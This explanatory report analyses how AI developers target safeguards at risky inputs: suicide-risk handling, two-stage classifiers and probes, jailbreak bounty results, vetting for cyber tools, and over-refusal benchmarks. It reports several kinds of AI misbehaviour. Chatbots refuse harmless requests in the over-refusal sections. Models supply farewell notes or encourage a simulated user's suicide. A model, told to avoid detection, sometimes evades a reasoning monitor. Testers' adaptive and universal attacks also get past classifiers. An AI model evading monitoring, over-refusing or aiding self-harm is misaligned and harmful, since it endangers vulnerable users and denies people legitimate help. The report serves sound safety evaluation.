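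Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If half of the responses were acceptable and the clinicians guessed, they would agree 50% of the time, so 74% agreement would be about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians using a detailed scoring guide were reasonably consistent, with a reliability of 0.77. Reliability is a different statistic from percentage agreement, so the two results can't be compared directly.

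The people at risk are also hard to find among so many users. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In every million messages, it would flag 450 correctly and 9,995 by mistake, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. A stricter threshold for flagging would reduce false alarms but miss more people in danger. In August, OpenAI said that when its filters failed to block something, it was usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was.

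For long conversations, OpenAI built another set of hard cases from real-world scenarios and reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". It did not say whether that meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of failing, almost every conversation with a hundred replies would contain a failure. Users in the test conversations asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, so the dangerous request was explicit by the time the model had to respond.

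### Carrying warning signs forward

A person can also express distress in one chat, then ask an ordinary-looking question in a new chat that shows none of the earlier messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries" for this problem. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to pay more attention to earlier signs within a single conversation.

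The company reported these gains in safe responses on its own hard cases:

| Kind of case | One long conversation | Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI says performance "improved by" these amounts, but it does not give the starting rates or say whether the amounts are percentages or percentage points. The phrase normally means a relative gain. If the model used to respond safely in 40% of cases, a relative gain of 50% would raise that to 60%, while a gain of 50 points would raise it to 90%.

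Either way, the earlier system responded inadequately in at least a third of these long test conversations about suicide, because a rate can rise by half only if it starts at 67% or below, and by 50 points only if it starts at 50% or below. The October models had scored over 95% on long conversations with an explicit request. The tests used different cases and perhaps different models, but the contrast suggests that long conversations are most difficult when the danger becomes clear only gradually.

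In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations, so some contained mistakes. Using them also requires the company to keep sensitive notes about its users, though only for a limited time.

### Questions that clinicians graded by risk

In a study published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues tested whether chatbots respond to different levels of risk as clinicians would want. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated 30 questions related to suicide from very low to very high risk, based on how likely someone would be to use the answer to attempt suicide. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and collected 9,000 responses.

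The chatbots did well at the extremes, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026). None directly answered a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. They hardly distinguished among the intermediate risk levels. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time and low-risk ones 73% of the time. Claude answered high-risk questions 69% of the time and Gemini 20%, according to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*.

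The chatbots were least consistent at intermediate risk, but "intermediate" covers every level between the lowest and the highest, and the worrying failures were at the second-highest. Gemini also declined harmless questions about suicide statistics, so its low rate was not a sign of better judgement.

The very-high-risk category had only six distinct questions, however often the researchers repeated them. Even if those six were a random sample, a chatbot that answered none of them might still answer up to 39% of all such questions.

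Cantor and colleagues, who include McBain, repeated the test in March 2026 with the same questions and newer versions of five chatbots, the original three plus Grok and Llama. They tested both the public apps and the application programming interfaces (APIs), which other companies use to build the models into their own products. APIs leave out many of the apps' safeguards, so the difference between the two sets of results gives a rough estimate of the effect of those extra safeguards. The table shows totals for all five chatbots combined, calculated from the results for each question.

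| Clinicians' risk rating | Questions | Direct answers through API | Direct answers in app | Difference in points | Share of direct answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 100% | 99% | 1 | 1% |
| Low | 5 | 100% | 98% | 2 | 2% |
| Medium | 10 | 87% | 71% | 16 | 19% |
| High | 5 | 80% | 48% | 32 | 40% |
| Very high | 6 | 25% | 5% | 20 | 81% |

Direct answers became less common as the risk increased, so these chatbots distinguished between risk levels better than the earlier ones had. The apps' extra safeguards reduced direct answers most in percentage points for high-risk questions, and most in proportion for very-high-risk ones. By both measures, the reductions were larger for these two groups than for less risky questions. Direct answers to less risky questions are often the right response, so the smaller reductions there are partly over-refusal.

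Responses to high-risk questions were still the least predictable. The share that the apps answered directly ranged from 18% for Grok to 85% for Gemini, which had been the most cautious chatbot in the earlier study. In the highest-risk category, 125 of the apps' 138 direct answers were to a single question, and Gemini's app gave 83 of those. Safeguards can therefore work well across a category but fail almost completely on one question in it.

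Cantor and colleagues measured whether a chatbot answered, but not how dangerous the answer was. Of the direct answers to questions in the two riskiest categories, 74% included a referral to a crisis service or professional. A referral may help some people, but the answer still contains the information they asked for.

### Long conversations with simulated users

Both sets of graded questions consisted of single messages, so they cannot show what happens as a crisis develops. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran the largest independent test of longer exchanges in 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

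Digital Trends reports that recent models almost never explicitly encouraged suicide, whereas some older ones had reinforced delusions in up to 82% of simulated chats. But according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), most of the recent models were too willing to help with farewell notes and similar writing tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some encouraged the user to seek support but supplied the harmful material in the same reply. An evaluation that only checks for a hotline number would mark such a reply as safe.

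Other researchers tested the effect of conversation length directly, with conflicting results. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), safety fell as users kept up the pressure, to as low as 15% in the longest conversations tested. A model's safety on the first message did not reliably predict how it behaved later. But these users were deliberately persistent, so the result applies better to determined users than to everyone who has a long conversation while in distress.

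A team at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models with a simulated user whose delusions grew over 116 turns. The safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on, 404 Media reports. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Grok encouraged the simulated user's suicide, IBTimes UK reports. A long conversation can help a capable model because it contains more evidence that something is wrong.

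*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also found no single pattern. Researchers sent fifteen models the same 30 messages from a user developing psychosis, one for each day, and the models' behavior followed four trajectories. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day instead of replying. Doing so stops a model from reinforcing a delusion but leaves the person without a reply at the most serious point.

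Tests like these can exaggerate how often safeguards fail in normal use. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that a chatbot built for mental health support failed much more often on test sets than in 20,000 real conversations. That result doesn't show how well the chatbot handles emergencies, because most real conversations are not emergencies and the most serious failures may be too rare to affect the average.

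### Teenagers and alerts to parents

Teenagers may be harder to protect because they often disclose distress indirectly or over several messages, and Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots handle both kinds of disclosure badly. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with stricter limits on subjects such as suicide. Parents who link their accounts can choose to receive alerts.

Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, published a test of ChatGPT on 7 October. Researchers posing as teenagers used more than 4,000 prompts, and some spent up to an hour discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Only a handful of alerts reached the accounts registered as their parents', according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Clinical reviewers considered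 much of the crisis advice sound, but ChatGPT failed to suggest professional help in more than a quarter of the cases where they thought it necessary, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*.

OpenAI disputes the results and says most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the missing alerts are weak evidence of how the finished system works, though the timing would not obviously explain the missed referrals. Common Sense Media sponsored a California law on chatbot safety, and the institute that ran the test is partly funded by the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings.

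According to Business Today, alerts came only on much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If the delay in activating the controls does not explain this, the alert system became more sensitive as the conversation history grew, even though a longer history may make a model's own replies less safe. The alerts would then be least useful to parents when a teenager's crisis is sudden.

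### Which pattern fits best

In both studies, the chatbots most reliably refused the questions that clinicians rated riskiest, and the apps' extra safeguards removed the largest share of direct answers to those questions. So protection does not simply fall as clinician-rated risk rises. The evidence better fits a weakness in the middle of the scale, if the middle includes serious requests whose purpose is unclear. Examples include Transluce's farewell notes and the cases in OpenAI's May tests, where an ordinary-looking request became dangerous only in light of earlier messages.

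Longer conversations make this worse for some models, especially when the user keeps pushing, but the better models in the New York and London test became more careful as conversations went on. Long conversations seem most dangerous when a system overlooks earlier warning signs or gives in to pressure, and both failures can be avoided.

This conclusion rests on clinicians' ratings of messages, though, not of the people who might send them. Someone in acute danger can ask a question that looks only moderately risky. Suppose a safeguard responds well to 95% of explicit messages and 60% of indirect ones. If four in five people in acute danger express themselves indirectly, it will respond well to only 67% of them. A safeguard could therefore respond best to the most dangerous questions and still respond poorly to many of the people in most danger. Finding out whether this happens would require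 following real users over time, and Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had done this for young people.

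## Whether concentrating safeguards on the riskiest inputs works

Developers concentrate protection in several ways. They can run a lightweight check on every request and send only the suspicious ones to a stricter check. They can build a classifier for one high-risk subject, such as chemical weapons. They can also limit a dangerous capability to vetted users. The best protected commercial systems now combine all of these with general safety training, which applies to every request.

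Combining checks that need little computing with checks that need more is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper on monitoring the company's own models, traces the idea to software from 2001 for finding objects in images. That software ruled out most of the negative examples with little computing and used more on the ambiguous cases.

### The arithmetic of two checks

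Suppose a first check catches 95% of harmful requests, and a second catches 99% of the harmful requests that reach it. Together they catch

0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 94%.

The second check never sees what the first one missed, so the pair can't catch more than 95% however good the second check is.

False alarms depend on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the first check wrongly sends 5% of harmless requests to the second, which wrongly flags 1% of those. The table shows what happens to a million requests at these rates.

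| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Passed on by the first check | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by the second check | 94 | 500 | 16% |

About five in six requests that the two-stage design flags are harmless, but the second check alone would do much worse. If it ran on every request with the same error rates, then for every million requests it would catch 99 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. It would also have to process 20 times as many requests. The two-stage design misses five more harmful requests per million but raises only a twentieth as many false alarms.

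The calculation assumes that the second check wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless requests it receives. Those requests have already been flagged as suspicious by the first check, so they are more likely to include a toxicology student's homework than a request for a cake recipe. If the second check wrongly flagged 10% of them, it would raise 5,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of flagged requests would be harmful. A developer therefore has to measure the second check on the requests that the first one sends to it, because results from ordinary traffic will be too favourable.

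It also assumes that one request in 10,000 is harmful. If the true figure were one in a million, only about 0.2% of flagged requests would be harmful. And it treats the error rates as fixed, although attackers look for requests that a check misses. If an attacker got half of their requests past the first check, the pair would catch less than 50% of that attacker's requests, even if the second check were still 99% accurate.

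### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons

The best documented classifiers for a high-risk subject are Anthropic's, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The team began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow and which to block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then wrote harmful and harmless examples for every rule. To make the examples more varied, the team translated and reworded them and added known styles of attack.

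They trained two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. To cover a new danger, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones. This partly solves the shortage of training examples for rare hazards, but only for hazards someone has thought to write a rule about.

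Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers in place. Because the model was the same in both tests, the difference is the classifiers' effect on these attacks. The classifiers prevented about 82 unsafe responses per hundred attacks, or 95% of those that would have succeeded. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but this increase was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

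Those attacks were a fixed set, so Anthropic also paid people to try to break the system. In a two-month programme, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal attack, one that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, though Sharma and colleagues report that some participants extracted harmful information. Nobody got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than six of the ten questions.

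The bounty tested a prototype that refused too many harmless requests. The low refusal rate comes from an updated version, so the two results come from different systems.

Anthropic then ran a public test in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. About 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal attack. Anthropic says participants had advantages a real attacker would lack. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it would normally have fixed weaknesses and investigated users who kept setting off the filters. Even so, the result shows that a safeguard that stops 95% of a fixed set of attacks can fail against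 a few hundred people who keep trying for a week.

### The cheaper two-stage version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made the protection harder to get past while using less computation. Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. It then added a check that needs less computation and runs before the exchange classifier, and finally replaced that check with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it writes. The model has already done most of the computing that a probe needs, so running one takes almost no extra computation.

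Paid testers attacked each version with questions about weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
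| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage, small classifier first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage, probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Most of the saving from the probe follows from simple arithmetic. If the first check costs *c* times as much as the second, and a share *e* of traffic goes on to the second, then

cost compared with running the second check on everything = *c* + *e*.

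The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the second check and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the two stages together used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second check on all traffic. With the probe, which used almost no compute and passed on 5.5%, the total was about 0.055. That is about one-eighth as much, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues measured. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

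The gain in protection is less certain. The newest system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. At the last generation's rate, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. At the earlier two-stage system's rate, a result this good would have happened by chance about half the time. The versions also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through. The results do support the conclusion that Anthropic cut the cost of protection by more than 95% with no sign that the protection became weaker.

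Bounty programmes can also miss what the best attackers would find. No bounty participant found a universal attack on the system that used a small classifier first. But according to a footnote in the same paper, experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic reports no universal attack on the newest version after about 1,700 hours of testing.

In a month of real Claude traffic, the newest version passed 5.5% of exchanges to the second check and flagged 0.05% overall. These figures are close to those in the invented example, but they don't show that 16% of its flags were correct, because that share also depends on how many harmful requests Claude received. Anthropic says refusals fell 87% from the 0.38% it first reported, but they fell only about a third from the rate for the last-generation system in the table.

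Another difference from the example is that the real design combines the probe's score with the classifier's to make the final decision on exchanges the probe flags. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two ordinary classifiers did, so combining them caught attacks that either alone would have missed. This helps only with exchanges the probe flags, because the classifier doesn't run on the others.

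The first check in OpenAI's two-stage biology filter looks only at whether a conversation is about biology, while Anthropic's looks at whether it seems to be an attempt to get something harmful. Filtering by subject sends far more harmless conversations to the second check, since every biology student will trigger the first. But it should also send on the kind of concealed hazard that Wintermute and colleagues wrote, which looks like normal laboratory work. The second check would still have to recognise the hazard.

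### Protection for the strongest models of 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection against misuse: the model's own refusals, filters that monitor conversations as they happen, and later reviews that can lead to bans.

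Some of this protection depends on who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also restricts what ordinary users can reach. A second Axios article, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), says that only a small group of trusted testers would get the most powerful cyber tools. Access to the rest of the model began with selected organisations and then widened to paying customers.

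Vetting helps with dual-use requests in security because an engineer can show an employer's authorisation and a criminal can't. It moves the problem from judging requests to judging people, and OpenAI lists the ways this could fail: someone could take over a trusted user's account, or a trusted user could go beyond their authorised work. Users can also split a harmful project into steps that are each allowed, across several sessions or accounts, which a check on single requests would miss.

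OpenAI accepts some failures in its biological safeguards, such as one answer getting past one layer, because it expects that someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated help with many separate problems. If that is right, a safeguard that fails occasionally can still be useful when each attempt risks a ban. The argument is weaker for universal attacks, which let a person keep getting answers, and for cybersecurity, where a single working attack tool may be enough.

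Some of Astra's protection is untargeted. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with outside tools for harmful actions that the model takes without being asked, which it says requires significant computing power. Filtering for suspicious requests would be little use here, because the user's request may be innocent. The monitoring covers the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. In tests that instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, so even compute-intensive monitoring is not always reliable.

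Anthropic uses similar layers. Its May 2025 plan for models with dangerous weapons knowledge, the ASL-3 standard, lists real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact, access controls, a bug bounty and rapid fixes. In July 2026 the company applied the same protections to Claude Opus 5 as to the earlier Opus 4.8. It judged that Opus 5 could help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones.

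For cybersecurity, Opus 5 has a two-stage filter like the one for weapons, with a probe followed by a classifier. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security software, reports that the filter lets anyone look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which users receive. Attackers need to search compiled programs more often than developers do. Vetted security workers can ask Anthropic to lift some of the blocks. The rule is a practical way to handle dual use because a classifier can tell source code from a compiled program far more easily than it can tell a defender from an attacker. It will still sometimes allow an attacker who has stolen the source code or block a defender who has only the compiled version.

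Anthropic limits Claude Fable 5's cyber capability instead of having it refuse security tasks. When the cyber classifiers detect such a task, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers. Anthropic reports that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. If the classifiers raise a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

### What outside testers found

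OpenAI says Astra resists attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its tests used a fixed set of attacks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of them from an attacker model not used in Astra's training. But the attacker models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly and the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. A second test used attackers that adapted over several messages, and counted Astra as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra improved on this test too, which is better evidence.

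Outside testers have mostly measured what Astra can do, which shows how much its safeguards have to block. OpenAI reports that the security company Irregular had Astra attempt 226 tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it broke into none of the fully hardened targets. Astra also got the highest scores that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, has recorded so far on two versions of a virology test.

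In tests, safeguards take longer to break than they used to, but testers can still break them. The time needed to get past some models' safeguards in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, and testers eventually defeated every system they tried. AISI says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal attacks. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

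These results are consistent with the clean scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests by Timm and colleagues, whose attacks did not adapt to the models' replies. Ready-made attacks now rarely get past the best targeted safeguards, but experts who adapt their attacks can still do so in hours or days. A six-hour delay may stop most people if the company notices repeated attempts and closes the account, but without monitoring it only slows them down.

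### A test of category-specific protection

The weapons classifiers add protection for one subject on top of general safety training. A developer could instead rely on separate safeguards for each kind of harm and send each request to the right one. In *HiRoute*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on small open models and found that it gave much weaker protection than a single general safeguard.

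They used learned prompts, which are strings of numbers that steer a model without changing its parameters. One general prompt covered all harmful requests, and four others covered cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence. A router, a small classifier that reads the model's internal representation of a request, estimated how far each of the four categories applied and mixed the prompts accordingly.

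| Safeguard | Mistral 7B, safe responses | Mistral 7B, helpfulness (of 10) | Zephyr 7B, safe responses | Zephyr 7B, helpfulness (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt only | 91.5% | 5.3 | 93.0% | 6.1 |
| Category prompts only | 71.0% | 7.4 | 72.5% | 7.2 |

Without any added prompt, the two models responded safely 54.0% and 62.7% of the time. The category prompts raised these rates, but both models still responded safely 20.5 points less often than with the general prompt. Safe answers under the category prompts were more helpful because they tended to explain the risk or offer a lawful alternative where the general prompt produced a flat refusal. However, the judge scored helpfulness only on safe answers, so the two prompts' helpfulness scores cover different sets of answers.

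Chen and colleagues suggest that many test requests did not fit neatly into any of the four categories. The router then spread its weights over several prompts, none of which suited the request, and no general rule covered what they missed. Better routing might not have helped much, since in a related test on Mistral, using the router instead of weighting all four prompts equally raised the share of safe responses only from 65.2% to 69.8%.

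Some of the gap may come from differences in training data rather than from targeting. The general prompt was trained on 1,200 examples, while the four category prompts shared 1,000 from a different collection. An equal amount of suitable data for each category might have narrowed the gap.

In the full HiRoute design, the router first decides whether a request is risky. Harmless requests go straight to the model, and risky ones get the general prompt plus the mix of category prompts. On three other benchmarks, this raised the share of safe responses from 53.2% to 93.2% for Mistral and from 40.2% to 94.8% for Zephyr, and the answers were as helpful as before or slightly more helpful.

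Nearly all of the safety came from the general prompt. Chen and colleagues kept the combined length of the prompts at 20 units and varied how they divided it. With 19 units for the general prompt and one for the category prompts, Mistral responded safely 93.7% of the time. That rate fell to 85.5% with 11 units for the general prompt and nine for the category prompts. Shifting length to the category prompts made the model less safe, although its answers became more helpful.

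The order of training also mattered. When the team trained the category prompts first and added the general one afterwards, 74.8% of responses were safe, compared with 93.2% when it trained them together. A general safeguard is evidently not enough if it is not trained alongside the category prompts.

The combined design still depends on the router's first decision. On held-out requests, the routers for the three main models identified between 80% and 89% of the risky ones. Zephyr's router had the lowest rate, 80.3%. If it did no better on the benchmarks, and the requests it missed received safe responses only at the unaided model's rate of 40.2%, the whole system's rate could not have exceeded about 88%. It reached 94.8%, probably because the team skipped the safety prompts only when the router rated a request more than 95% likely to be harmless. In a separate check on Mistral, raising this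 threshold from 50% to 95% increased safe responses from 82.0% to 95.0% and lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 points.

The study used small models from 2023 and 2024 and tested mainly single messages, and the team checked only 20 of the automated judge's verdicts by hand. The attacks also targeted the unprotected models, so nobody tried to fool the router. The exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems, but those that use a router will still depend on its first decision being correct.

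### When targeting pays

Three quantities determine how well a targeted system protects against risky requests:

safe-response rate = *r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *g*.

Here *r* is the share of risky requests that the first check recognises, *t* is the safe-response rate on those requests with the targeted safeguard, and *g* is the safe-response rate on the requests the check misses, which get only the general safeguard. The table assumes that *t* is 99% and uses values of *g* close to Mistral's rates with and without the general prompt.

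| Share of risky requests recognised | Weak general safeguard (*g* = 54%) | Strong general safeguard (*g* = 93%) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 92.3% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 67.5% | 94.8% |

If attackers learn to avoid the first check and its recognition rate falls from 85% to 30%, the system loses 25 points with a weak general safeguard and about three with a strong one. Targeting the riskiest inputs therefore helps when it adds to general protection, but becomes dangerous when a developer uses it as a reason to neglect that protection.

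Protection can depend heavily on one layer. Anthropic reported that without the classifiers, Claude's safety training stopped only 14% of the 10,000 attacks. Those attacks included many that Anthropic already knew to be effective, and newer models resist attacks better, but an attack that got past the classifiers would have met little resistance. Attacks on subjects that the classifiers don't cover would also meet little resistance, which may be why Davies' team found that biological safeguards took much longer to break than others.

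Targeted safeguards are well suited to chemical and biological weapons because the subject is usually recognisable and few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous details. The BioTIER results for Google's filter on Gemini 3.1 Pro independently support this. But a second check can't help when the first misses a dangerous theme, as most models in BioTIER did with one theme.

Concentrating safeguards on the riskiest inputs is harder in cybersecurity because so many requests are dual-use, and developers have had to add vetting to their filters. The approach works worst for people in crisis, since a system that saves its best response for obvious emergencies will miss many people who express distress indirectly.

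## How targeting the riskiest inputs can backfire

A targeted safeguard can leave people worse off in several ways. Researchers have shown some of these in experiments, most thoroughly the refusal of harmless requests. Others, such as driving people towards less safe systems, have been argued for but not shown in experiments. The most direct example of a safeguard backfiring is the extra training that made Qwen3-4B easier to attack in one way, though that training did not single out high-risk subjects.

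### Refusing harmless requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also includes 200 unsafe questions, made with small edits to the safe ones, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions alone.

Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Removing Meta's system prompt cut those figures to 14% and 15.6%. A small model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, but it complied with even the most unsafe ones. Adding a safety instruction made it safer, but it then fully refused 9.6% of the safe questions. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions and all but one of the unsafe ones, so even in 2023 a model could do fairly well on both kinds of question.

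*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the method. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts in ten categories, then rewrote each one into five harmless prompts on a similar subject. Three other models voted on whether the new prompts were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that at least three leading models refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts to detect models that simply answer everything.

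Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For 32 models, a correlation of 0.89 means that the two ranks typically differed by only about four places.

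A correlation across models does not show that making one model stricter causes over-refusal, because developers who train for safety may differ in other ways. But Cui and colleagues tested four models with and without an added instruction to be both helpful and safe. With the instruction, all four refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused around 20% and 10% more.

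Whether such an instruction backfires depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose these figures are percentage points, and harmless borderline requests are 100 times as common as harmful ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo would then refuse about 157 more harmless requests for every additional harmful one it stopped, and Mistral Large about 50. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the instruction would do more harm than good unless answering a harmful request did at least 157 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. A ratio that high is plausible for requests about nerve agents but unlikely for requests for insults.

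### What newer models have changed

Over-refusal fell sharply in some model families on OR-Bench. Llama 2's largest version refused 96.0% of the hard harmless prompts, and Llama 3.1's 70-billion-parameter version refused 3.0%. Claude's rate fell from 91.0% for Claude 3 Opus to 43.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Gemini's rose from 9.7% for 1.0 Pro to 88.0% for 1.5 Pro, as it became much better at refusing harmful prompts. The rates are high because Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts because models had refused them. This selection also makes models that weren't used in it look better, so some of the apparent progress may be regression to the mean.

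By August 2026, leading models did too well on XSTest for it to distinguish between them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless requests. These models have largely stopped refusing questions about how to kill a computer program, but they still refuse many harmless requests that are subtler.

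Jordan also found that most of Claude Opus 5's over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard prompts came from the filter that screens requests before they reach the model. Making the model itself less cautious would not prevent the filter's refusals.

Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's training for safe answers also made GPT-5 substantially more helpful, because the model moved from flat refusals towards safe alternatives and partial answers without usable detail. This weakens the link between safety and over-refusal only inside the model, because a guardrail that blocks a request outright prevents the model from writing a partial answer.

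### Whether a stricter guardrail always costs more

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that no guardrail can reduce the harm it lets through without either blocking harmless material, making answers less useful or slowing the system down.

Part of this claim is certain for a single classifier, because a stricter threshold can never reduce the number of harmless texts it blocks. The claim is much less obvious when a developer switches to a better classifier, which could block fewer harmless texts and also miss fewer harmful ones.

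Kumar and colleagues tested 22 guardrail set-ups on five collections of harmless prompts and five of attacks. The table gives the average F1 score for each group of five, calculated from their results.

| Guardrail | Harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Bedrock | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| NeMo Guard | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Enkrypt API | 0.95 | 0.93 |

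Azure and Bedrock fit the argument, since one was lenient with both attacks and harmless prompts and the other was strict with both. The Enkrypt product does not, because it had the highest average score on attacks of all 22 set-ups, did well on harmless prompts and was among the fastest. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, and their team created at least three of the five attack collections, so an independent test might be less favourable. Either way, these results do not demonstrate a strict trade-off.

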